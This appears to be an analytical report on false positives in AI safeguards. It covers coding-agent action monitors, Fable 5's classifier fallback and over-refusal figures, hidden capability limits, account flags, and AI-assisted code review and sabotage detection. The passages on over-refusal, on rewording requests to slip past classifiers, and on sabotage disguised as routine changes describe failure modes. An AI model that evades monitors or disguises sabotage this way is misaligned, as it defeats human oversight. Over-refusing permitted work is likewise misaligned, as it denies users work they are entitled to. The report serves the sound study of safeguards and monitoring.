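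OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The monitor denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended transfers of data and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading files to outside servers. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that the monitor allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. Some of those misses may therefore be mislabeled harmless actions.

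Synthetic cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's monitor caught 94% of synthetic attempts to send data out and 83% of real overeager actions, though the kinds of harm also differ. OpenAI's monitor scored 90.3% on synthetic overeagerness, but this does not show that it is better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's 83% was on real cases.

### Giving the monitor the missing context

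By default, auto mode trusts only the user's working folder and the project's own shared repositories. If an agent tries to send code to another of the company's repositories, the monitor blocks the action because it can't verify that the destination is safe, and retrying doesn't change that.

Users can fix this by describing their organisation in ordinary prose. Anthropic advises them to start with the company's code-hosting accounts and main internal services, which it has found resolves the most common false positives. This is better than loosening the whole monitor, because the same command is still blocked if it points to an unknown server. The user removes a false alarm without giving up much recall. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft the description from the project's files and recent commands. Anthropic has not published any measurement of how much the false positive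 rate falls afterwards.

A user can also clear a block by telling Claude that the action is allowed. The message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and it normally covers one action. Codex lets the user approve one retry of a denied action, but the monitor reviews the retry too and can still refuse it.

Auto mode never approves an action that it classifies as data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to outsiders. If the classification is wrong and the destination is not on the trusted list, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which takes considerably more effort than a retry.

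OpenAI recommends dealing with frequent, routine requests before they reach the monitor. If Codex keeps asking to write to a neighbouring folder that the user is willing to let it change, the user should add that folder to the sandbox instead of configuring the monitor to approve each request. The monitor then reviews fewer requests, so it has fewer chances to deny one wrongly. These permissions have to be narrow, such as a rule that allows one project's test command.

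Some companies and engineers limit auto mode for certain work. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, the head of platform engineering configured it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. The engineer at Nuro approves actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. An engineer at Gusto does the same for work on live infrastructure, according to Vorwerck. All three accept more interruptions where a mistake would be embarrassing or expensive.

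### Changes since the measurements

Auto mode was optional when it appeared on 24 March 2026, and its monitor then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August it became the default for individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic has since made it the starting mode on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, so someone who wants an agent to work overnight has to select auto mode or approve the necessary commands in advance.

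The monitor has also changed. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, follows a much longer list of rules, and gets some information that the original lacked, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work or whether a repository is public. These additions could lower the false positive rate by supplying context, or raise it by giving the monitor more reasons to block. Anthropic's August announcement includes several new measurements of missed harm but no new false positive rate, so the 0.4% figure describes the monitor as it was in the spring.

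OpenAI's figures are also dated. In April, Trębacz and colleagues evaluated a monitor that ran on GPT-5.4. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, according to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement. Users or their employers choose whether to turn Auto-review on, and OpenAI has turned it on for its own staff.

### Productivity claims

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. In the announcement, Anthropic does not say who these users were compared with or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups. Auto mode was optional on those plans when Anthropic published the figure, so early adopters may have been the developers who already relied most on agents. If they already shipped 25% more pull requests before switching, auto mode would not have increased their output.

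The gains would also differ between users. Auto mode saves time for someone who had been approving every command. Someone who had been running Claude Code with all checks off now has a monitor that sometimes blocks them, and probably works slightly more slowly and more safely. An average over both kinds of user is therefore a poor guide to the effect on either. Pull requests are also a rough measure of output, because a developer can split the same work into more of them, and each one still needs a review.

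Vorwerck reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The monitor may not be the only cause, because auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which would lengthen runs even if nothing checked its actions. Some of the time saved may be lost later if the agent guesses wrong about something it would otherwise have asked.

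OpenAI has published no comparable figure for output. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review than in manual mode, and that by April most of the tokens used by OpenAI's staff in the Codex desktop app came from Auto-review sessions. The token share shows that staff like Auto-review for big jobs, but it may overstate how often they use it, because a single agent running all night can use as many tokens as dozens of short sessions.

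Anthropic could run a better test because it changed its defaults at different times. Auto mode became the default on Team plans in mid-August but stayed opt-in on Enterprise plans for a while longer. Anthropic could compare the change in pull requests per developer between the two kinds of plan during those weeks, counting every developer whether or not they kept the new default. Team and Enterprise customers differ in many ways, but those differences would matter less if their output had followed parallel trends before the switch.

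## Flagged requests handed to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker model from the company's Opus line usually answers instead. In auto mode, by contrast, the same agent tries again after a block. Fable 5's fallback is the closest public case of deferring to a trusted model. With this approach, the loss from false positives is the false positive rate multiplied by the difference in value between the two models' work.

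Fable 5's classifiers guard against misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model. Opus is a safe substitute because it would be less help to someone building a weapon or breaking into a network, not because it is better aligned. Anthropic rated the level of misaligned behaviour in the model underlying Fable 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

Some lessons from flagging users' requests also apply when developers distrust the model itself. In both cases, a false flag does little harm if the weaker model can do the task, flags mostly affect certain kinds of work, and one flag can move much more than one request to the weaker model. Other lessons don't apply, because a question about viruses is a clue to what a user wants, but a misaligned model could do harm while working on any subject. Developers can also reduce false flags by checking who the user is, but this doesn't help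 them judge the model's aims.

### From Fable 5 to Opus

The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check every request. They look for offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that could help make weapons, distillation (extracting the model's abilities to train a competitor), and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers read everything the model reads, including its memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block.

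This may explain some of the stranger reports. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* mentions a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation whose Claude Code sessions could switch models on the first turn. If the project's files were about infectious disease, they could have triggered the biology classifier regardless of what the user typed.

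At launch, Opus 4.8 answered requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Opus 5 now answers the biology and chemistry requests, while Opus 4.8 still answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back often fails because the text that caused the flag is still in the conversation. A false flag on the fifth message of a 40-message conversation can therefore move 36 messages to Opus.

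Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that sending the same request again produces another refusal, since the request itself causes the flag. They also note that if several agents work in one session, only the flagged agent moves to Opus, which limits the damage.

Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, get the automatic switch to a weaker model only if they ask for it on each call. Without it, they get no answer when a request is falsely flagged.

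### Who pays for the retry

Switching models partway through a long conversation can be expensive. A model normally stores its processing of the earlier text and reuses it at a tenth of the usual input price. A new model has to process all of that text itself, at 1.25 or 2 times the usual price.

In June, Anthropic absorbed most of this cost. It charged nothing for input if the classifier blocked a request before Fable 5 produced any output. It also billed Opus's reading of the conversation as if the conversation were already stored, which cut that part of the bill by a factor of 12.5 to 20. Customers still paid for Opus's answer and for anything Fable 5 had written before the block. Developers who ran the retry themselves had to claim the discount within five minutes.

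By September, Anthropic had started charging for requests that trigger its biology, distillation or language-model-development classifiers, even if the block comes before Fable 5 writes anything. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free.

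Charging for refusals makes it more expensive to search for wording that gets past a classifier. But a customer whose harmless request is refused also pays for both the refusal and Opus's answer. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request with 100,000 tokens of history would cost about $1 before any discount for stored text. That is a small charge for one request, but the customer would keep paying it if an agent triggered the same classifier all day.

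### What "under 5% of sessions" counts

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure counts every session with at least one fallback, including those where the flagged request was harmful, so it is not a false positive rate. But if the share were just under 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 98% of the flagged sessions would be harmless. The figure would then be close to the share of harmless sessions that fall back from Fable 5 at some point.

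The share of sessions that switch to Opus is much higher than the share of requests flagged. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests. Neither number measures the work lost. A session that switches on its last message counts the same as one that runs on Opus from the start.

### Who loses the most

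The average also combines people whom the classifiers almost never affect with people whom they affect constantly. Independent testers ran into this when they tried to grade Fable 5 in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter The Batch, collects their results:

| Test material | Share refused or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
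| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, made up of long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first with Opus answering the refused questions and then with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.2% to 55.6% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. A customer who looked only at the overall index would miss this drop.

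On GPQA, Opus supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that many. The combined score was still among the best. With the fallback on, a false flag does almost no harm on short questions that both models can answer.

Long tasks are different because, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the loss from diversion, but a lower pass rate for diverted tasks is what one would expect.

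Suppose 1,000 people use Fable 5 equally often, and 40 of them work in security or biology. If 80% of the specialists' sessions and 1.9% of everyone else's fall back to Opus, the average is 5%. If Opus's work is 80% as useful as Fable 5's, the average loss in usefulness is 1%, but the specialists lose 16% and everyone else loses less than 0.4%. These numbers are made up, but any average of 5% could come from a similar split.

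A change in the classifier can also put a new group of users at a disadvantage. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July after a suspension, it added a cybersecurity classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The blog Rentier Digital reports that 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus in a test the next day by a project called BridgeMind. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mostly because BridgeMind gave those nine tasks zero. A real user would have received Opus's answers, so the score exaggerates the loss. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often debugging requests are flagged, but debugging is ordinary work for a large share of the model's users.

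### Hidden safeguards with fewer false positives

Anthropic originally treated requests about frontier language model development differently from those in other restricted areas. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less well and without telling the user. TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original description, which lists three ways to weaken the answers: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, and making small changes to its weights. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without similar safeguards.

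It estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This figure is one safeguard's share of traffic, so it can't be compared with the 5% of sessions. A small share of all traffic can also be a large share of an affected organisation's traffic. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers, or 3% if they used it ten times as much.

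Anthropic justified hiding the safeguard partly by the need to limit false positives, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it passes, so a visible safeguard has to be robust and takes time to get right. Users get no such feedback from a hidden one, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

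Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access appalling. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepts that Anthropic is entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even though they are frustrating. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, other critics worried that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

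Some critics opposed the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

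Anthropic reversed the policy about a day after launch and apologised for making the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The reversal makes sense even if false positives did increase, because a hidden one does more harm. A researcher who sees a notice can use another model or report the mistake, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for days. If a hidden false positive costs $500 in wasted work and a visible one costs $5, a visible safeguard would have to produce more than 100 times as many to do more damage. Secrecy also affects people whom the classifier never flags, since they can't tell an ordinary bad answer from a deliberately weakened one. And users can't report false positives they never see, so outsiders couldn't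 check whether there were very few.

### The August biology update

Fable 5's biology classifier was extremely broad at first. The day after launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus. The breadth was partly deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and says it made Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch.

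Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology. Misuse could be catastrophic, and legitimate research can look much like an attack. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Building a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists would have had to use Opus during that delay anyway, so launching early helped other users without making biologists worse off.

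In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and clinicians get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to Opus, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

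The 85% fall in fallbacks does not measure the fall in false positives, because some fallbacks are on requests that Anthropic wants to block. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on such requests, and the new one causes 150. If the new classifier still catches all 100, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it catches only 80, false positives have fallen to 70, and 20 risky requests now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no recall figure.

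Anthropic also counts a block as a false positive only when the request falls outside the restricted subjects. A vaccine researcher's harmless virology question falls within them, so blocking it counts as correct. The researcher still loses Fable 5's help, and a more accurate classifier won't restore it unless the rules change.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, has 85% fewer biology interventions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology reduction may be the August improvement reported again. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 also has classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is better at biology than Opus 5, and it hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

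### Flags that follow the account

Four months before Fable 5, OpenAI was already sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this arrangement for a coding model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was. The monitor has two tiers, a detector tuned for high recall and a classifier that reasons about what the detector finds, much like the two stages in auto mode.

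OpenAI also adds up the risk from each account over time. In principle, this separates attackers from ordinary users better than judging a single request, because many suspicious questions are stronger evidence of an attack than one. But professionals who test companies' defences also ask many suspicious questions. Their false flags all come from the same legitimate work, so adding them up makes these users look even more like attackers.

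Mistaken flags can then affect much more than the flagged requests. OpenAI says that, for some GPT-5.6 models, a high volume of apparently risky requests can temporarily lead to extra checks on everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to security or biology. The user can wait for the check or retry on a faster, less capable model. Leaving this choice to users is sensible because they know whether the task needs the stronger model, which is information the classifier lacks.

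The rules for the API are harsher. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the system may occasionally flag legitimate security work. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily cut off access to the model, including for a whole organisation if it hasn't given each user a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If an organisation of 200 people were mistakenly suspended for a week, it would lose 1,000 working days of access.

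### Verified access

Both companies offer to relax the safeguards for people who prove who they are. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, people who often used GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep access to its advanced capabilities. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations.

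Verification lowers the base rate of attackers. Suppose an attacker is 100 times as likely as an honest user to send a particular request. If one unverified user in 10,000 is an attacker, the request has about a 1% chance of being malicious. If the rate among verified users is one in a million, the chance is about 0.01%. A developer can then allow the request from verified users and keep blocking it from everyone else. This helps the specialists who lose most from false positives, without weakening the classifier for unverified users.

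But it helps only those who qualify. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations, which excludes students and independent researchers. OpenAI doesn't approve applicants automatically, and a company with a managed workspace can't extend its access to its customers. Approval for one model may not cover the next. Anthropic gives organisations already in its cybersecurity programme access to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the programme doesn't currently include Opus 5.5.

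## Code review when people cannot read every change

Most software companies have a second person read each code change before it goes live. Coding agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. At Meta, the changes that people merge roughly doubled in length over a year, and each developer made 51% more of them, mostly because of agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers now get to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

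Meta's RADAR system merges some low-risk changes without a person reading them. OpenAI's code reviewer points out faults for people to check but leaves the decision to them.

### How RADAR decides what people can skip

RADAR treats changes differently depending on who or what wrote them. If a fixed program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, engineers approve the program once and its changes merge without individual AI review. A change written by an AI has to pass three checks:

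- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as anything covered by financial reporting law, and any automated source that Meta hasn't vetted.
- A model called Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and the estimate has to fall below a cutoff.
- A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit fits a safe category, such as removing unused code. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

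Approved changes wait for a set time before merging, so a person can still step in. If an agent works from a standard set of instructions, those instructions also need a 60-day record with no incidents, and RADAR limits how many changes made using them can merge each day.

By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. In some parts of Meta, the cutoff for AI-written changes is the safest 20%, or 50% if the instructions have a strong safety record. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cutoff, and one has effectively dropped the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model.

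Meta set these cutoffs strictly at first and then loosened them, in one case from the 25th to the 50th percentile. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.3%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser cutoff did not reduce safety, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or compare incident rates before and after the change. The change may have worked well, but readers can't tell from these figures how much time it saved or how much harm it let through.

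### What each cutoff would catch

Tests of an earlier version of the risk score give a clearer view of the tradeoff. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, ranked 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused a serious incident. The table shows how many of the 305 reviewers would see if they started with the changes that the best model rated riskiest:

| Share of changes read | Incident-causing changes included | Changes read per incident |
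|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 (26%) | 113 |
| 10% | 129 (42%) | 140 |
| 50% | 270 (89%) | 335 |
| 100% | 305 | 594 |

Additional review has diminishing returns here, much as it did in the earlier review budget calculation. Reading the safer half as well would cover only 35 more incident-causing changes, or one for every 2,600 changes read. This low yield is the argument for letting the safer half merge without review.

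However, Meta's process already included peer review, so these 305 changes had all passed it. The data does not show how many incidents reviewers prevented. Suppose they caught a third of the changes that would otherwise have caused incidents. Skipping review in the safer half would then cause about one extra incident per 5,200 changes. At $5 a review, skipping would save $26,000 for each extra incident, and a serious outage at a company of Meta's size could easily cost more. The one third is a guess, but a company needs some estimate of the share that reviewers catch to choose a cutoff sensibly.

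### The one-fiftieth incident rate

By the time of the 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that engineers reverted them one-third as often.

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so this doesn't show that it is fifty times better than human review. In the 2023 data, the riskier half of changes caused incidents at 7.7 times the rate of the safer half, even though Meta reviewed both in the same way. RADAR's other rules also favour routine work and sources with clean records, which could account for much of the remaining gap. Adams and colleagues calculate RADAR's incident rate over all the changes it reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not merge. If they counted incidents only from the changes it merged,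 it would be fairer to divide by those changes alone, which would reduce the difference from fifty times to about 31.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also say that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That conclusion is more relevant than the one-fiftieth figure, although the experts judged this in hindsight.

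A better comparison would include only low-risk changes and vary whether a person reviewed them. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, comes close. Vercel used a language model to label each pull request high or low risk, and let the low-risk ones merge without approval. Engineers later reversed none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

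With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Authors could still ask for a review, and may have done so when they were unsure of their work. The reviewed low-risk changes had a reversal rate of 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the whole codebase before the experiment, so selection alone can make a group of changes look much safer.

Vercel's reviewers also had more time for risky changes. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about 5, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with hardly any scrutiny. Only one change caused an incident and had to be rolled back, and a person had approved it even though the model had labelled it high risk.

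### Extra reviewers for the riskiest changes

Meta also uses its risk score to add human review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes that the score placed in the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the change's author tried to merge without dealing with the risk. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

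The extra attention increased the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold by 9.6%, and reviewers left 6% more comments. Changes took only 0.45% longer to process. Because Meta assigned the changes at random, the trial is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the RADAR comparison. It did not measure incidents, though, and a change with a lower risk score may not be safer.

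Code authors also abandoned 13% more changes. Paraspatki and colleagues take this as a sign of caution, but false positives may also have led people to drop safe changes. In the 2023 data, fewer than 1% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused a serious incident, so most of the abandoned changes would probably have done no serious harm. Some may have been poor work that was worth dropping anyway.

### Which comments are worth a developer's time

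OpenAI's code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, comments on possible faults in a change. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking any comment costs $5, and a wrong one costs another $20 by distracting the developer and reducing trust. A comment is worth making if it has at least about a 21% chance of being correct. If checking takes an hour and costs $30, the chance has to be at least about 42%. A comment about a typo that saves $2 isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

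Checking a comment can take a long time. In a talk on her team's work, Maja Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment on her own code and discovering after an hour that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain.

OpenAI accepted missing somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms because it expected developers to bypass a noisy tool and then get no protection from it. This is plausible, given how many users of coding agents switch off permission prompts. But Trębacz and colleagues did not test it by giving some developers a noisier reviewer and counting how many stopped using it.

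Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the released reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures the reviewer's precision, because developers may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one, and those who gave up on the tool no longer react to it.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. The reviewer and the agent use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The similar response rates can't rule this out, because authors respond only to the faults the reviewer mentions.

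When OpenAI uses automated checks to train its coding models, it accepts more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes, because no developer has to read the alarms.

Later results are consistent with OpenAI's reviewer making few comments and missing many problems. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that it left about 0.9 comments per pull request, whether or not OpenAI's agent had written the code. GitHub's Copilot left 2.35 on its own product's pull requests and 1.49 on others. According to *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark from the National University of Singapore, OpenAI's reviewer passed only 20.1% of the tests, although 84% of the comments by the four agents studied were useful.

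Giving the reviewer more context can help. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes letting teams write down rules that only experienced colleagues would know, such as which message names other software depends on. With these rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report in OpenAI's tests, compared with 58.3% without them. The tests also included harmless changes, but Srikanth gives no false positive rate and warns that broad rules easily create noise.

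### Skipping review or directing it

The same kind of mistake has different costs in each system:

| System | A false positive wastes | A miss lets through |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | A human review of a harmless change, and the wait for it | A harmful change that no person has read |
| Meta's extra reviewer | A second reviewer's time, and perhaps some abandoned work | A risky change with only the usual review |
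| OpenAI's code reviewer | The author's time, and some trust in the tool | A fault that a human reviewer may still notice |

A system that lets changes skip review should flag changes readily. A false positive only sends people back to a review they would have done anyway, while a miss removes the last human check, which is why Vercel tuned its model this way. A system that comments on changes people will read anyway can leave out uncertain comments.

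When an AI reviewer rarely comments, people may start to mistake its silence for approval. Suppose one change in five has a serious fault, and the reviewer catches 20% of these faults and raises no false alarms. A change that gets no comment still has a 17% chance of a serious fault, compared with 20% before review. Trębacz and colleagues have already seen developers begin to rely on clean reviews. A company that wants to merge changes based on an AI review should set a much stricter standard for approval than for comments.

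Skipping review also means fewer people understand the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors question staff at AI developers about selected pieces of work, and that staff answer without using AI. If staff failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they didn't understand. Random sampling would be a poor way to find rare harm, however. If one in 2,600 skipped changes were harmful, a company would have to examine about 12,000 of them to have the same chance of finding one.

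### From accidental defects to deliberate harm

Experience with ordinary defects is good evidence of how much code people can review and how they respond to false alarms, but much weaker evidence of how well a risk score would catch sabotage. Meta trained its score on past incidents, nearly all of them presumably accidents, whereas a saboteur can deliberately choose a change that looks routine.

In the 2023 data, merging the half of changes scored as safer would have let through 11% of those that caused incidents. If the score could not distinguish sabotage from ordinary work, the same cutoff would let through half of the sabotage, or more if the sabotage looked especially safe. A hidden weakness may also never cause an outage or prompt a reversal, so low incident and reversal rates don't show that the code has no hidden weaknesses.

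Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, built a separate detector for malicious changes. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues explain in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that no ready-made collection of malicious pull requests existed, so they built one from real and simulated attacks and added harmless changes, including some that looked risky.

The first versions had a false positive rate of over 10%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week on nearly 10,000 pull requests. Over six months, the rate fell to 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week, mainly because of better instructions and examples. The other reported figures imply a recall of at least about 87% on the test cases. If one pull request in 10,000 were malicious, a security team would get about four alarms a week, a manageable load, and between a fifth and a quarter of them would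 be correct.

*From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes a second model, added later, that investigates flagged changes by looking up files, earlier edits and the author's history. On 690 test changes, false positives fell from 17 to zero, and the reported accuracy implies one missed attack both before and after. The extra evidence seems to have removed false alarms without causing more missed attacks. But the test is small and includes only attacks that Datadog already knew about or could imagine, so the detector could catch a much smaller share of sabotage by a misaligned model.
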